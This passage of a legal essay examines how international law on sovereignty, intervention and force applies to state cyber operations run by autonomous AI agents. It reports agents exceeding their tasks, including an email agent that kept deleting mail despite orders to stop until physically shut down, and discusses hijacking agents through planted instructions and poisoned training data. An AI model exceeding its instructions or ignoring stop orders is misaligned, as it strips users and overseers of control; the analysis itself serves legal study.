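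Chinese officials may have supplied the missing message at a reported meeting in Geneva in December 2024. INDOPACOM's *Legal Vigilance Update #27* (2025), a bulletin by lawyers at the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, says they linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that US officials took this as a veiled threat. The bulletin relies on the *Wall Street Journal* for this account. The lawyers call the episode a leap in "coercive statecraft", which sounds closer to intervention than to force. If the account is accurate, there is some support for both descriptions. The remarks connected the access to American policy on Taiwan, which the United States is free to decide. But they were indirect, and nobody is reported to have said what China would do with the access.

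States have condemned threats of force much less consistently than actual force, and they have said very little about threats in cyberspace. Hurel and Mott recommend in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* that governments work out their red lines, including when crossing one might amount to a threat or use of force. If a state announced such a line for its power grid, an intruder would find it harder to claim that its presence there was not a threat.

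### What agents change

As with intervention, Schmitt thinks autonomy makes no legal difference, because whether an operation breaches sovereignty depends on its effects and the function it disturbs. That seems to state the rule correctly. The harder problem is evidence, because the distinction between spying and preparing an attack depends on purpose, and agents leave fewer clues about it.

Evidence of an intruder's purpose was never very good. Hollis and van Benthem note that a state needs the same kind of access to spy on a system as to damage it, and that many operations reach further than intended. The 2020 compromise of SolarWinds software exposed about 18,000 users, although publicly known harm was limited to a few hundred. Investigators could still learn something from an intruder's choices. A team that read diplomats' email was probably spying, while one that ignored the email and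 mapped the substations probably had another purpose.

An agent with a broad instruction to explore a network and keep its access may copy data and also leave code in systems that control critical operations. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 03* describes a hypothetical power company that uses some of its systems for administration and others to control critical operations. An agent sent to copy contracts from the administrative systems might find a connection to the control systems, follow it as it would any other, and leave a copy of itself there to survive a reboot. An operator who found that copy would reasonably suspect sabotage, even if the state that sent the agent wanted only the contracts.

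Investigators can also make the reverse mistake and assume that an agent is only there to spy. Older sabotage programs had to contain instructions for the damage they would do, so finding those instructions was strong evidence of purpose. A general-purpose agent doesn't need them. The same copy that has been sending documents to its operator for a year could start opening circuit breakers after one new message, so the absence of destructive code is weak evidence that the agent will only be used for spying.

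Agents may sometimes leave better evidence than human hackers do. They often work from instructions in ordinary language, and a captured instruction to "keep access to the control system until ordered otherwise" would be hard to explain as espionage. A careful state, though, would keep such instructions on its own servers or word them vaguely. Because captured instructions can be used as evidence, a state that is only spying would benefit from telling its agent to stay out of control systems and leave no copies there.

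This problem gives victims a reason to prefer the African Union's rule, which treats every unauthorised entry as a breach. Nobody would have to work out what the agent was for. The drawback is that every act of cyber espionage would then be a wrongful act that could justify countermeasures. If agents make it easy to run thousands of intrusions, states would also have thousands of legal grounds for countermeasures.

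### Whether AI will change states' interests

Kurosaki argues that AI may push reluctant states towards the stricter rule. Many governments want AI systems that do not depend on foreign suppliers, and by January 2026 more than 50 countries had nearly 130 initiatives to that end. States that build their own systems acquire training data and model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), which they then need to protect.

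An effects test protects AI model weights and training data poorly. A spy who copies a model's weights causes no damage or loss of functionality, because the original keeps running normally. The British rule on intervention doesn't help either, because the theft doesn't force a state to make any decision. Yet the victim can never get the copy back, and the thief can remove its safeguards. Data poisoning, in which someone corrupts training data to give a model hidden behaviour, may show no effect for months or years. Kurosaki concludes that the United States has avoided endorsing the rule that would let it call such operations unlawful, but he does not say that it must now adopt that rule.

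His account of the interests is persuasive for theft, but less so for poisoning. He cites research which found that an attacker could have poisoned parts of major datasets for as little as $60 by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still linked to. The attacker would not have had to enter anyone's network, so a ban on unauthorised access might not apply.

Kurosaki also says that customary law appears to be moving towards a ban on any unauthorised access. That is probably too strong, since by his own account most Western states still require some effect, or interference with government functions, before they consider an intrusion a breach of sovereignty. Japan relies on that freedom for its new policy of entering and neutralising attackers' systems. The United States also has more to lose than most states from a strict rule, because it spies so much, and it can already respond to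 theft with sanctions and indictments.

Washington could also argue for something narrower than a general rule. Under Lahmann's approach, it could claim that stealing model weights or tampering with a training system breaches a specific rule derived from sovereignty, without treating ordinary espionage as a breach. Other governments might find that distinction self-serving, particularly those without advanced models of their own.

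## Whether many small operations add up, and how practice can move the thresholds

A state that applies an effects test to sovereignty, as Canada and Germany do, may find no breach in an intrusion that halts one small company's work for an afternoon. But an agent can repeat that intrusion thousands of times, and the victim state would then want to judge the campaign as a whole. Lawyers call this approach the accumulation of events. They developed it for border raids and guerrilla attacks, and it is still disputed.

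### Border raids and the International Court

Israel used this argument in the 1970s under the German name *Nadelstichtaktik*, or needle-prick tactics. According to Opinio Juris' *Deterring the Next Invasion* (2023), Israel bombarded Palestine Liberation Organization strongholds in Lebanon and justified this by the combined effect of many small attacks, none of which had to qualify as an armed attack on its own.

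The United States used similar language in late 2023, after militias linked to Iran repeatedly attacked its forces in Iraq and Syria. The Lieber Institute's *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* (2024) notes that American statements about the airstrikes that followed stressed the repetition of the attacks, which had done little damage. This emphasis is a little odd, because the United States sees no gap between force and armed attack and so has less need to add incidents together. It may have been addressing governments that do see a gap.

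The International Court of Justice has considered accumulation in three cases and rejected the self-defence argument in each. In *Nicaragua* (International Court of Justice, 1986), the Court looked at raids from Nicaragua into Honduras and Costa Rica. It said it had so little information about the raids' circumstances and motives that it was difficult to decide whether they amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack.

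After a missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* in 1987, the United States attacked Iranian oil installations. In the resulting case, *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for the missile, and that the alleged series of Iranian attacks was not an armed attack. Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality* points out that the judges considered the missile strike both "in itself" and "in combination with the rest". In *Armed Activities* (2005), the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda, the court remarked in passing that Uganda's military incursion was not a necessary or proportionate response to a "series of transborder attacks".

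The judges asked whether raids counted "collectively", which suggests that smaller incidents could together amount to an armed attack. But they have never found an armed attack on that basis, and they have not said which incidents a state may combine.

### Composite acts

The law of state responsibility includes a more general version of this idea. Under Article 15 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state can breach an obligation through a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs once there are enough acts to constitute the wrong, and it then extends back to the first act in the series.

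Lawyers disagree about which obligations a state can breach in this way. On the narrow reading, which the Commission's commentary supports, Article 15 covers only rules about systematic conduct. Apartheid, for example, is a different wrong from a single act of racial discrimination. The rule on sovereignty doesn't obviously belong in this group, because one overflight can breach it.

Just Security defends a broad reading of Article 15, under which a composite act can breach almost any obligation. The article's text does not contain the limit described in the commentary, and tribunals have applied the concept of a composite act to rules that are not inherently systematic. For instance, they recognise "creeping expropriation", in which a government takes a foreign investor's property through a series of measures without openly seizing it.

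This example supports the broad reading well, but it resembles some cyber campaigns more closely than others. In a creeping expropriation, every measure harms the same investment. Repeated attacks on one country's payment system are similar. Attacks on a bakery, a garage and a dental practice are less similar, unless a lawyer treats the whole economy as the target.

The article also argues that accumulation should apply at every level of the law, because every use of force is also an intervention and every intervention also breaches sovereignty. This is too simple, because a state that destroys a radar station may not be trying to control any protected choice, and the United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is itself a rule. Adding incidents together increases the harm, but it doesn't by itself show coercion. If coercion means compelling a state to act, a thousand outages without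 a demand are no more coercive than one. But if it means taking away a government's control, many outages might do that even where one could not.

Christian Tams, a scholar of the law on force, once warned that the accumulation doctrine could become an "open-ended license to use force". This common objection is weaker for wrongs below the use-of-force threshold, because a state that adds up incidents to show a breach of sovereignty gains no right to use force, although it may gain a right to take countermeasures.

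### What has to link the incidents

The *Tallinn Manual* experts would combine cyber incidents if there is convincing evidence that they are related and were carried out by the same actor, or by actors working together. Schmitt and Pakkam found that the states that had addressed the point agreed with the experts. Austria also accepts accumulation, and several other positions address the link required between incidents.

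| State or organisation | What the incidents may add up to | What must link them |
|---|---|---|
| France | An armed attack | Coordination, and one author or several acting in concert |
| Singapore | An armed attack | One author or several acting in concert |
| Belgium | An armed attack | Links "in time, source, and cause" |
| NATO | An armed attack | The allies decide case by case |
| Canada | A breach of sovereignty | They form "a series of cyber activities" |

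Small operations must have a common author to be counted together, but that should not be enough. If a state copies a ministry's email in March and disrupts a port in June, the two operations have little to do with each other unless the state was pursuing the same aim in both. A pattern, such as attacks on one industry at the same hour each week, is mainly evidence of a common author or aim. Shared software is poor evidence of either if anyone can download it, as with ARTEX.

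Brigadier-General Paul Ducheine, of NATO's Defence College, takes accumulation much further in the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026). He imagines three incidents in Europe on one day in 2031. A corrupted phone update disables payments and sets off riots, ransomware halts trains and leads to a fatal collision, and sabotage cuts the power in Stockholm. The evidence points to Russian and Belarusian operatives and hackers with ties to Russian intelligence. In his scenario, NATO considers the effects, victim states and attackers together and finds a single armed attack.

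Ducheine relies on a common goal or a coordinated campaign to connect the attackers, and draws on an older formula about incidents with the "common purpose of destabilizing the victim State". He accepts that such a decision would be the first of its kind and a significant shift. It would also be risky, because a government under attack can easily see a common purpose in events that happen on the same day. If it then used force in self-defence against the wrong state, it would commit a grave breach of the Charter.

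### 4,000 firms and 60 million euros

Suppose a state sends an agent against a country with an annual output of 500 billion euros. The agent halts work at 4,000 small firms for six hours each. Each firm loses 2,500 euros an hour, or 15,000 euros in all, which brings the total loss to 60 million euros. The agent destroys nothing, and every firm is working again by the evening. The firms are 1,200 haulage companies, 400 pharmacies and 2,400 businesses in unrelated trades.

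| What the lawyer counts | Loss | Breach of sovereignty on an effects test? | Prohibited intervention? | Use of force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | €15,000 | Probably not | No | No |
| The haulage companies | €18 million | Possibly, especially if they all stop together | Possibly, if the state wants a trade concession or the government loses control of supplies | Very unlikely |
| The pharmacies | €6 million | Possibly, if patients are at risk | Possibly, if the disruption to health care is serious enough | Unlikely, unless people die |
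| All 4,000 firms | €60 million | Probably | Depends on the aim, or on loss of control | Very unlikely |

Counting by sector is useful because the amount of money lost can be a poor guide to the strength of a legal claim. The pharmacies lose a third as much as the haulage companies, but their closure may give the victim state a stronger claim. Canada, for example, includes health care among the government functions that sovereignty protects.

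The whole campaign still falls far short of a use of force. Sixty million euros is slightly more than an hour of this country's output, whereas Norway's test for economic harm requires widespread effects and destabilisation. If the agent repeated the campaign every week for a year, the loss would be about 3.1 billion euros, or 0.6% of annual output, and Norway might then have an argument that force had been used. An armed attack would still be much harder to show. Schmitt and Pakkam quote the late Yoram Dinstein, a leading authority on self-defence, who doubted that purely financial losses could qualify as an armed attack but thought the case would be clearer if the victim's whole economic infrastructure were on the "verge" of collapse.

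Accumulation therefore matters most in practice for sovereignty and perhaps intervention, although states have mostly endorsed it for armed attacks. Under the African Union's position, accumulation does not affect whether there is a breach, because the campaign would already count as 4,000 breaches. Under the British position, the victim would need to show intervention.

Timing also affects whether harm adds up. If the agent stops all 4,000 firms at nine o'clock on a Monday, the disruption is national. If it stops 20 firms a day, the campaign lasts 200 days and costs 300,000 euros a day. The total financial loss is the same, but there is never a national disruption. Financial losses add up over time in a way that loss of functionality often doesn't, so a state that relies on accumulation should explain which kind of harm it is adding.

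The victim has another argument that doesn't depend on Article 15. If the attacking state gave its agent one instruction, the 4,000 outages could be the effects of a single operation. Lawyers discuss NotPetya as one operation rather than analysing each infected computer separately. This argument may work better against an agent than against human hackers, who might have chosen their targets in separate operations over several months. The victim would still have to prove that the state gave a single instruction.

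### How agents exploit the thresholds

Limited resources used to constrain how often a state could repeat cyber operations. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment on the war in Ukraine, where Russian cyber operations became cruder within weeks of the invasion as the initial technical resources ran out. Agents relax that limit because a state can run many copies and use them against a whole industry at once. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 of computing to take over AISI's Zero Energy network. At that price, 4,000 intrusions would cost about $672,000, roughly a hundredth of the damage in the example. Small firms would presumably be easier targets than Zero Energy.

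Cheap agents also let more states run such campaigns. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) expect smaller countries to gain influence from moderately sophisticated agents, but are unsure whether this will lead to more low-level skirmishes. They also thought that a single agent able to replace a skilled human was probably a decade or more away, a forecast that now looks much too cautious.

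Harm spread across many small victims is harder to total than harm to one large victim. A haulage company may tell its insurer and a pharmacy may tell nobody, so no government office sees the total. Criminal attacks add to the difficulty. Ransomware gangs claimed 6,883 attacks on their leak sites in 2025, according to a study cited by Just Security, and 4,000 outages caused by a state could easily be lost among them.

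The attacker can also adjust the effects, for example by telling its agent to restore every system within six hours and to avoid hospitals and power stations. A legal adviser might recommend the same limits to keep an operation lawful. The limits alone don't show whether the state is trying to obey the law or to do as much harm as it can without a clear breach, so the size and purpose of the whole campaign matter.

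Finally, agents can make related attacks look unrelated. Human teams tend to reuse tools and habits, which helps investigators connect their work. The Just Security article on accumulation warns that each agent may develop its own "operational signature", which would weaken the evidence that a campaign has one author. Marco Roscini, an international lawyer quoted there, had already observed that an attacker will probably not want the defender to realise its attacks are coordinated.

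Defenders can use AI to look for patterns too. Hugging Face used an AI model to reconstruct the intrusion into its systems, which involved about 17,600 actions, too many for human analysts to examine alone. But Hugging Face had records of its own systems. An investigator trying to connect outages at 4,000 firms would need records from many of them, and a small pharmacy may not keep any.

### How practice and silence can move a threshold

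Conduct that works around existing law could also change customary law over time. If states routinely disrupt small companies abroad, openly defend doing so and meet no legal objection, it becomes harder to argue that a rule forbids such disruption.

Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, states' failure to react to a practice over time can be evidence that they accept it as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government's silence is therefore not evidence of acceptance if it never discovered the intrusion, or if it knew its companies were offline but could not tell that another state was responsible.

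Political protest is harder to interpret because governments often call an operation "malicious" or "irresponsible" without naming a rule that it broke. They may lack proof, want to avoid pressure to respond, or want to remain free to conduct similar operations themselves. A single vague protest means little, but if victims protest this way for twenty years, a state that defends such operations can point out that nobody ever called them unlawful.

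What victims say can also matter in a particular dispute. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice took into account that Costa Rica had not alleged an armed attack in the Security Council, and that El Salvador had done so only years after the events. The court said the affected countries "did not behave as though there were an armed attack" at the time. Their conduct was evidence about that conflict and did not change the rule. But a government that treats the first 3,000 outages as ordinary crime may struggle to persuade others that they were part of a grave wrong.

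Practice seems most likely to erode the law where it is already disputed, as it is for brief outages and dormant access. Erosion seems much less likely for vote tampering or physical destruction, because so many states have said that these can be unlawful and almost nobody defends a right to do them. Secret operations do little to change custom in either case, but openly announced policies can do more. In August 2026 the White House allowed private companies to carry out offensive cyber operations, according to Risky Bulletin's *White House lets private companies carry out offensive cyber ops* (2026). Other governments know about that policy and can object to it, so their silence would be stronger evidence of acceptance than silence about a hidden intrusion.

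Victims can also move thresholds. Angela Morello, who wrote the 2024 Lieber Institute article on low-intensity operations, argues that states first used accumulation to treat several smaller uses of force as an armed attack. In cyberspace, they may use it to combine temporary disruptions that would not traditionally have counted as force. If enough states did this, the threshold for self-defence would fall. Routine operations could make small intrusions more acceptable while the responses to them made force easier to justify, and both changes would weaken the present limits on states.

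### The case for constant activity below force

In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), the strategists Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that constant activity below the use of force is unavoidable and that a state should get good at it. In their view, networks keep states in constant contact and always contain weaknesses, so a state that waits for an attack and threatens punishment will keep losing ground. A rival can gain a great deal by stealing designs or weakening institutions a little at a time, without doing anything that would justify war. They think a state should instead keep finding and using weaknesses before its rival does.

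In 2018, US Cyber Command adopted a similar approach called "persistent engagement", which includes operating in foreign networks to disrupt hostile activity close to its source. That year, Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet access of Russia's Internet Research Agency around the midterm elections. The outage was temporary, and small compared with a campaign against 4,000 firms, but a state that regards any unauthorised entry as a breach of sovereignty would presumably object to the method.

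The theory bears directly on customary law. Under the theory, rivals should develop shared expectations about acceptable conduct through repeated operations. Those expectations need not be legal rules, since states may learn to tolerate certain intrusions, as they tolerate spying, without agreeing that they are lawful. But when a government defends its routine operations as lawful, that claim can shape custom.

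Critics doubt that constant contact will stay stable. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University, warned in 2019 that rivals might answer persistent engagement with more aggression instead of backing off. Max Smeets, another cyber conflict scholar, has pointed to friction with allies when American operators work in networks on allied territory. Persistent engagement also raises a legal problem, because if every state may disrupt its rivals' operations at their source, each can describe its own intrusions as defence.

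Autonomous agents strengthen the critics' case. *When AI Runs the Operations* argues that serious escalation has been rare partly because the people running operations calibrated them carefully and could pause or abort them. It also quotes the US cyber strategy of March 2026, in which the US promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both network defence and disruption. Persistent engagement depends on operators who can judge how far to go, and people supervising thousands of agents would have much less opportunity to make that judgement.

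### Does autonomy change the law?

In Schmitt's view, using an autonomous agent doesn't change whether an operation violates sovereignty or the prohibition on intervention. On that view, a six-hour outage has the same legal status whether a person or an agent caused it. This has the advantage that nobody needs a new treaty to call an agent's operation unlawful, and a state can't use autonomy as an excuse.

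The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a November 2025 workshop where participants disagreed about whether AI would make cyber operations different in kind or only in degree. The discussion was mainly about military operations, but the disagreement also applies below the use of force. Some participants thought the difference would be only in degree, since the possible effects stay the same. Others replied that the technology was changing too fast to be sure, and that the number of operations might soon exceed what states could handle. The article concludes that AI makes no qualitative difference that would prevent existing law from applying.

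Both groups can be right, because they are partly answering different questions. The first is addressing what the rules require, and the second whether governments can apply them. Tsagourias (2023), in *Digitalization and its Systemic Impact on the Use of Force Regime*, similarly distinguishes uncertainty about a rule from uncertainty about the facts, and adds that each can make the other worse. If it is unclear how much disruption the law allows, for example, investigators don't know what to measure.

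The 6,883 ransomware claims in 2025 come to about 19 a day. A government could not investigate each one closely enough to learn whether a state was behind it and whether it was part of a series. If agents raised the number to 1,900 a day, the rules would be the same, but a much smaller share of any breaches of international law would get a legal response.

A flood of incidents could still change the law indirectly if other states mistook an overwhelmed government's silence for acceptance. Under the 2018 conclusions, they should not treat that silence as acceptance, because the government was in no position to react to each incident. The government could easily make this clearer by stating in its national position that it regards such campaigns as unlawful and that its silence about any one incident is not consent. Canada's sentence about a series of cyber activities already covers part of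 this, and other governments could adopt it without waiting for agreement at the UN.

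## When an agent does something its state did not intend

A state that runs thousands of agents will sometimes get results that nobody in its government wanted. In Buchan's example, a state sends software into another country's network to secretly copy data. The software adapts to what it finds there and deletes the data or shuts the network down, because that seems to serve its goal. The state intended only to copy the data, so it is unclear whether it has used force.

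Buchan described this as a future possibility because, as far as he understood, AI had not reached that stage. It happened in 2026, the year his article appeared. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July went far beyond their task, and an incident in February resembled his example on a small scale. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, report that a user told an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act by itself. The agent lost that restriction when it condensed its record of the task, and it began deleting emails. It kept deleting them despite repeated orders to stop, until the user physically shut it down.

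Suppose an intelligence service uses a cyber agent to copy files from a foreign railway. The agent deletes signalling data to hide its intrusion, and no trains run for two weeks. Ireland and several other states could well regard such an outage as force if it were deliberate. The service is part of the state, so attribution is straightforward.

### Three kinds of intent

The UN Charter doesn't say whether a state must intend to use force in order to breach Article 2(4). Most scholars who discuss the question think so, but they mean different things by intent. Buchan distinguishes three versions:

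- **Specific intent:** the state means to use force against a particular target, and hits it.
- **Hostile intent:** the state means to use force against a particular country, and does so, even if it hits the wrong target there.
- **General intent:** the state means to use force against somebody, and it doesn't matter which country suffers the harm.

| What the state wanted | What its agent did | Specific intent | Hostile intent | General intent |
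|---|---|---|---|---|
| To wreck a power station in country B | Wrecked a different one in B | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| To wreck a power station in country B | Wrecked one in country C | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| To copy railway data in country B | Deleted the data and stopped the trains | No breach | No breach | No breach |

Under any of these versions, the railway agent's state did not breach the ban, because it never meant to use force against anyone. However, Buchan notes that a state can also intend an effect it doesn't want, if it knows the effect is virtually certain. If the agent had wiped the data in every rehearsal, the service could hardly call the deletion unintended.

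### The case for requiring intent

Olivier Corten, Christian Henderson and Erin Pobjie, who have each written a book on the ban on force, make the main arguments. Pobjie points to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". That phrase implies a purpose, and the Charter's ban is in many ways a continuation of the pact. Buchan replies that Article 2(4) is much wider, because it prohibits force whether or not a state uses it to pursue a policy.

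Henderson regards force as a specific form of intervention. Intervention requires coercion, and he thinks that "unintentional coercion" is close to a contradiction. Buchan answers that the two rules have diverged, and that the rule on intervention now prohibits coercion while the rule on force prohibits violence. His answer is convincing, because a state that sends troops to rescue its citizens from a foreign riot can use force without trying to change any decision by the local government.

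Another argument that a use of force requires intent is that a threat of force does, and Article 2(4) bans both in the same sentence. Buchan thinks the two can still have different elements. A state could bomb someone by accident, but it is hard to see how it could accidentally threaten them.

The evidence from state practice is harder to dismiss. Corten cites several mistakes after which nobody invoked Article 2(4), including a Swiss exercise in 1968 in which five artillery shells landed in Liechtenstein. In the most debated example, American pilots using outdated maps bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. China complained of a gross violation of its sovereignty and of diplomatic law, but did not mention the ban on force. Henderson concludes that the United States had not breached the ban, because it had no hostile intent towards China.

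Buchan reads the same record differently, and thinks China, Russia and Iraq most likely considered fault irrelevant. China said the United States had "attacked" its embassy and had broken international law "whether deliberate or not". Russia and Iraq said the bombing violated the UN Charter. Buchan accepts that these statements would also fit a requirement of general intent, since the United States did mean to use force against someone. They would fit a negligence standard too, because the CIA had revised its map in 1997 and 1998 without noticing that the embassy had moved in 1996.

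The record is too thin to support either conclusion. Russia and Iraq opposed the whole bombing campaign, so they might have called it a violation of the Charter even if every bomb had hit its intended target. China may have left out Article 2(4) for diplomatic reasons.

Iran's reaction to the USS *Vincennes* incident is better evidence for Buchan. In 1988 the American warship shot down an Iranian airliner after its air defence system mistook the plane for a fighter. Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate, but also told the International Court of Justice that a mistake would not have made it "any less unlawful". But Iran referred to gross negligence and recklessness in the same argument, so it may have thought some fault was necessary. The two countries settled the case before the court ruled.

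Pobjie's own view is less strict than this debate suggests. In the Lieber Institute's *The Meaning of Prohibited “Use of Force” in Article 2(4)*, she treats intent as one of several elements that lawyers must weigh together, so a strong element can make up for a weak one. She says the action must be intended, not accidental. In her example, a state tests an anti-satellite weapon and the debris destroys another country's satellite. Although the state didn't aim at that satellite, Pobjie thinks the test could be a use of force if the harm was grave and the state was especially reckless, for instance because it gave no warning. By the same reasoning, releasing a barely tested agent into a railway's control network might be a use of force even if the state only wanted files.

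### Responsibility without fault

Buchan would drop the requirement of intent. In his view, a state breaches Article 2(4) if it causes forcible effects in another country, whether or not it was at fault. Lawyers call this objective responsibility.

His best evidence comes from national positions, none of which, among those published so far, says that a state must have acted intentionally or negligently. The United States lists intent as a factor to consider, but not as a condition. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the word "or" implies that intent is not essential. Still, most governments wrote these texts to explain how much harm amounts to force, and those that didn't mention accidents may not have thought about them.

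Buchan also argues that an intent requirement would leave gaps. For example, a defensive program might malfunction and attack computers in another country, which would then lose the protection of Article 2(4) because nobody had meant any harm. Intent is also hard to prove. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity who made a similar argument in March 2026, adds that with a machine-learning system the information needed to prove it may not exist. People may approve an operation days before the agent acts, and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that this delay lets a commander deny knowledge of what the system did.

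Haataja is stricter than Buchan. He would hold a state responsible for forcible effects even if they came from a programming error or an unforeseen interaction between the agent and its surroundings. He relies on the International Law Commission's statement that, unless a particular rule requires a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters". That statement supports his view only if Article 2(4) doesn't itself require intent, which is the point in dispute.

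This approach could turn an accident into a reason for war. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought intention was irrelevant even to whether an operation is an armed attack, and they had in mind spying that unexpectedly does serious damage. But they added that the victim would struggle to show that force was necessary in response. If the intelligence service admits the error and shuts its agent down, the victim no longer has an attack to defend against.

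### What counts as causing the harm

Buchan relies on causation, which has two parts, to limit objective responsibility. The first is factual causation, which is met if the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct. The railway case easily meets this test, since the data would still be there if the service had never launched the agent.

The "but for" test gives an odd result when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Buchan imagines several states attacking the same military communications system at once. Each can say that the system would have failed anyway, so under the test none of them is a factual cause. Some scholars would instead ask whether a state's conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the harm. Buchan finds little sign that international courts or governments have adopted this alternative. Cases like his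 may become more common as more states keep agents in the same networks.

Factual causation can also include too much, because almost any event has many causes. Legal causation limits these to conduct linked closely enough to the harm to justify responsibility. Courts developed the tests for it mainly to decide how much compensation a wrongdoer owes, and Buchan uses them to decide whether a state has breached Article 2(4) at all.

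Norway and the *Tallinn Manual* both treat directness as a factor. In its strictest form, this test covers only harm that follows in a single causal step, which is simple but excludes the knock-on effects that cyber operations often have. The United States asks whether an operation "proximately" results in harm. This test is more flexible but vague, and *The Causal Question in the Application of the Law* (Urs, 2023) objects that it allows lawyers to draw arbitrary lines between proximate and remote causes.

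Australia, New Zealand and the African Union refer to effects that a state expected or should reasonably have expected. Buchan prefers this foreseeability test, which is based on what a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen. Under this test, a government can't escape responsibility by remaining ignorant, and its lawyers can assess an operation before it starts.

| Case | Is the harm direct? | Is it proximate? | Was it reasonably foreseeable? |
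|---|---|---|---|
| The railway agent deletes data | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, if similar agents have done such things |
| NotPetya spreads beyond Ukraine | Doubtful | Arguable | Yes |
| An outsider hijacks an agent | No | Probably not | Yes, if the weakness was known |

### The agent's choice as a causal step

Whether the railway agent's deletion was direct depends on whether the agent's decision counts as a separate step between the human act and the harm. Saito and colleagues discuss a similar test in the law of armed conflict, under which civilians lose protection from attack by taking a direct part in the fighting. They argue that a worm only carries out the important decisions already made by the person who released it. An agent with a broad goal makes many of those decisions itself after release, so the harm is several steps away from the human act.

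Their reasoning may not carry over to states. The good reasons for being slow to strip a civilian of protection don't apply to a government that wants to avoid responsibility. A strict directness test would also reward states for giving vague instructions. A service that told its agent exactly which files to delete would be a direct cause, while one that said "get the data and don't get caught" might not be. A foreseeability test avoids this problem, because a state can foresee more harm from a vague instruction than from a precise one.

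### Code that spreads to other countries

NotPetya began in June 2017 with an infected update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself through company networks and disabled computers in dozens of countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied it. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" but did not call it a use of force.

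If the damage in Denmark had been serious enough to count as force, Denmark's claim under Article 2(4) would depend on what intent, if any, the article requires. If it requires hostile intent, Denmark would have no claim, because the attack was aimed at Ukraine. If it requires only general intent, Denmark would have a claim only if the attacker meant to use force in Ukraine. Under a foreseeability test, the attacker's aim would matter much less than whether it could have foreseen the damage abroad. Many foreign companies had offices in Ukraine on the same networks as their headquarters, and nothing in the code reliably kept it from spreading beyond Ukraine.

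Stuxnet also spread to other countries, but did no damage there because its destructive code worked only on the particular equipment at Natanz. So although the worm's escape was foreseeable, damage to machines elsewhere was much less so. Buchan seems to overlook this difference. He imagines a technician who accidentally releases an AI tool from a nuclear facility, and says the state would be responsible for harm abroad even if it had taken reasonable steps to contain the tool, because such code can be expected to escape. His argument is more convincing for a general-purpose agent, which may be able to damage any system it reaches, than for a program built to work on one type of machine.

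### Agents that outsiders hijack

An outsider might corrupt an agent's training data, or plant text in a file that the agent then treats as an instruction. In Buchan's view, only interference that was not reasonably foreseeable is a new and independent cause that breaks the link to the state that deployed the agent. If someone has already tricked the agent and the state sends it out again unchanged, the state is responsible for the next incident. The state would not be responsible if a highly sophisticated or unprecedented attack compromised an agent that it had good reason to think secure.

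Marques takes a similar view and points out that security specialists know several of these techniques well. Planted instructions are among the best-known weaknesses of language-model agents, so a state would find it hard to call an ordinary one unforeseeable. If the hijacker is also a state and redirected the agent against a hospital, it too caused the harm, and the victim can hold both states responsible. If the hijacking state only meant to cut the agent's link to its operator, its responsibility depends on whether it should have expected the agent to do damage without that link.

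### Whether the rule rewards testing

Buchan concludes that if a state hasn't tested its agent properly and can't predict what it will do, "almost all resulting effects can be considered reasonably foreseeable". This makes sense if the state should have foreseen that it was releasing something unpredictable, rather than each particular effect.

The conclusion depends on how likely the harm must be. Buchan defines the test as whether a reasonable state would have foreseen that the harm would occur in the ordinary course of events, but when he applies it to untested agents, he asks only whether the state would have foreseen that force might occur. If an agent deletes data in one out of 1,000 runs, a state that uses it once could cause a deletion but probably won't. If the state launches 4,000 copies and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one deletion is about 98%, so a harm that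 is hard to foresee in a single operation can be close to certain in a campaign.

The more lenient version could also make nearly everything foreseeable. After the incidents of 2026, every government knows that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts a similar change in British negligence law, where users may become easier to hold liable as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. Buchan considers the objection that everything is foreseeable and replies that the test is objective. That doesn't fully answer it, because a reasonable state would also know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. A better limit would be to ask whether the state should have foreseen a risk of this kind of harm so high that it had no right to impose it on another country.

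It may seem unfair that a state which tests its agent and records a risk thereby creates evidence against itself. Three states could have the same railway agent:

- The first doesn't test it. On Buchan's approach, it is responsible for almost any harm.
- The second finds that the agent sometimes deletes data, fixes the fault and tests it again. It has a good defence if the agent later fails in some unprecedented way.
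- The third finds the same fault, writes it down and launches the agent anyway. It is responsible for the deletions.

In principle, then, the rule holds the third state responsible for ignoring its records, not for keeping them, and the first state gains nothing from its own ignorance.

Proof is a bigger problem. The third state's test report would be very damaging if it leaked, while the first state has no report to leak. Victims will rarely see either state's files. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, no state has publicly disclosed, for an AI-driven cyber tool, the kind of legal review that the law of armed conflict requires for new weapons. A court could correct the incentive not to keep test records by drawing conclusions from a state's failure to produce any. Careful states would then have a reason to keep records, which would be their best defence.

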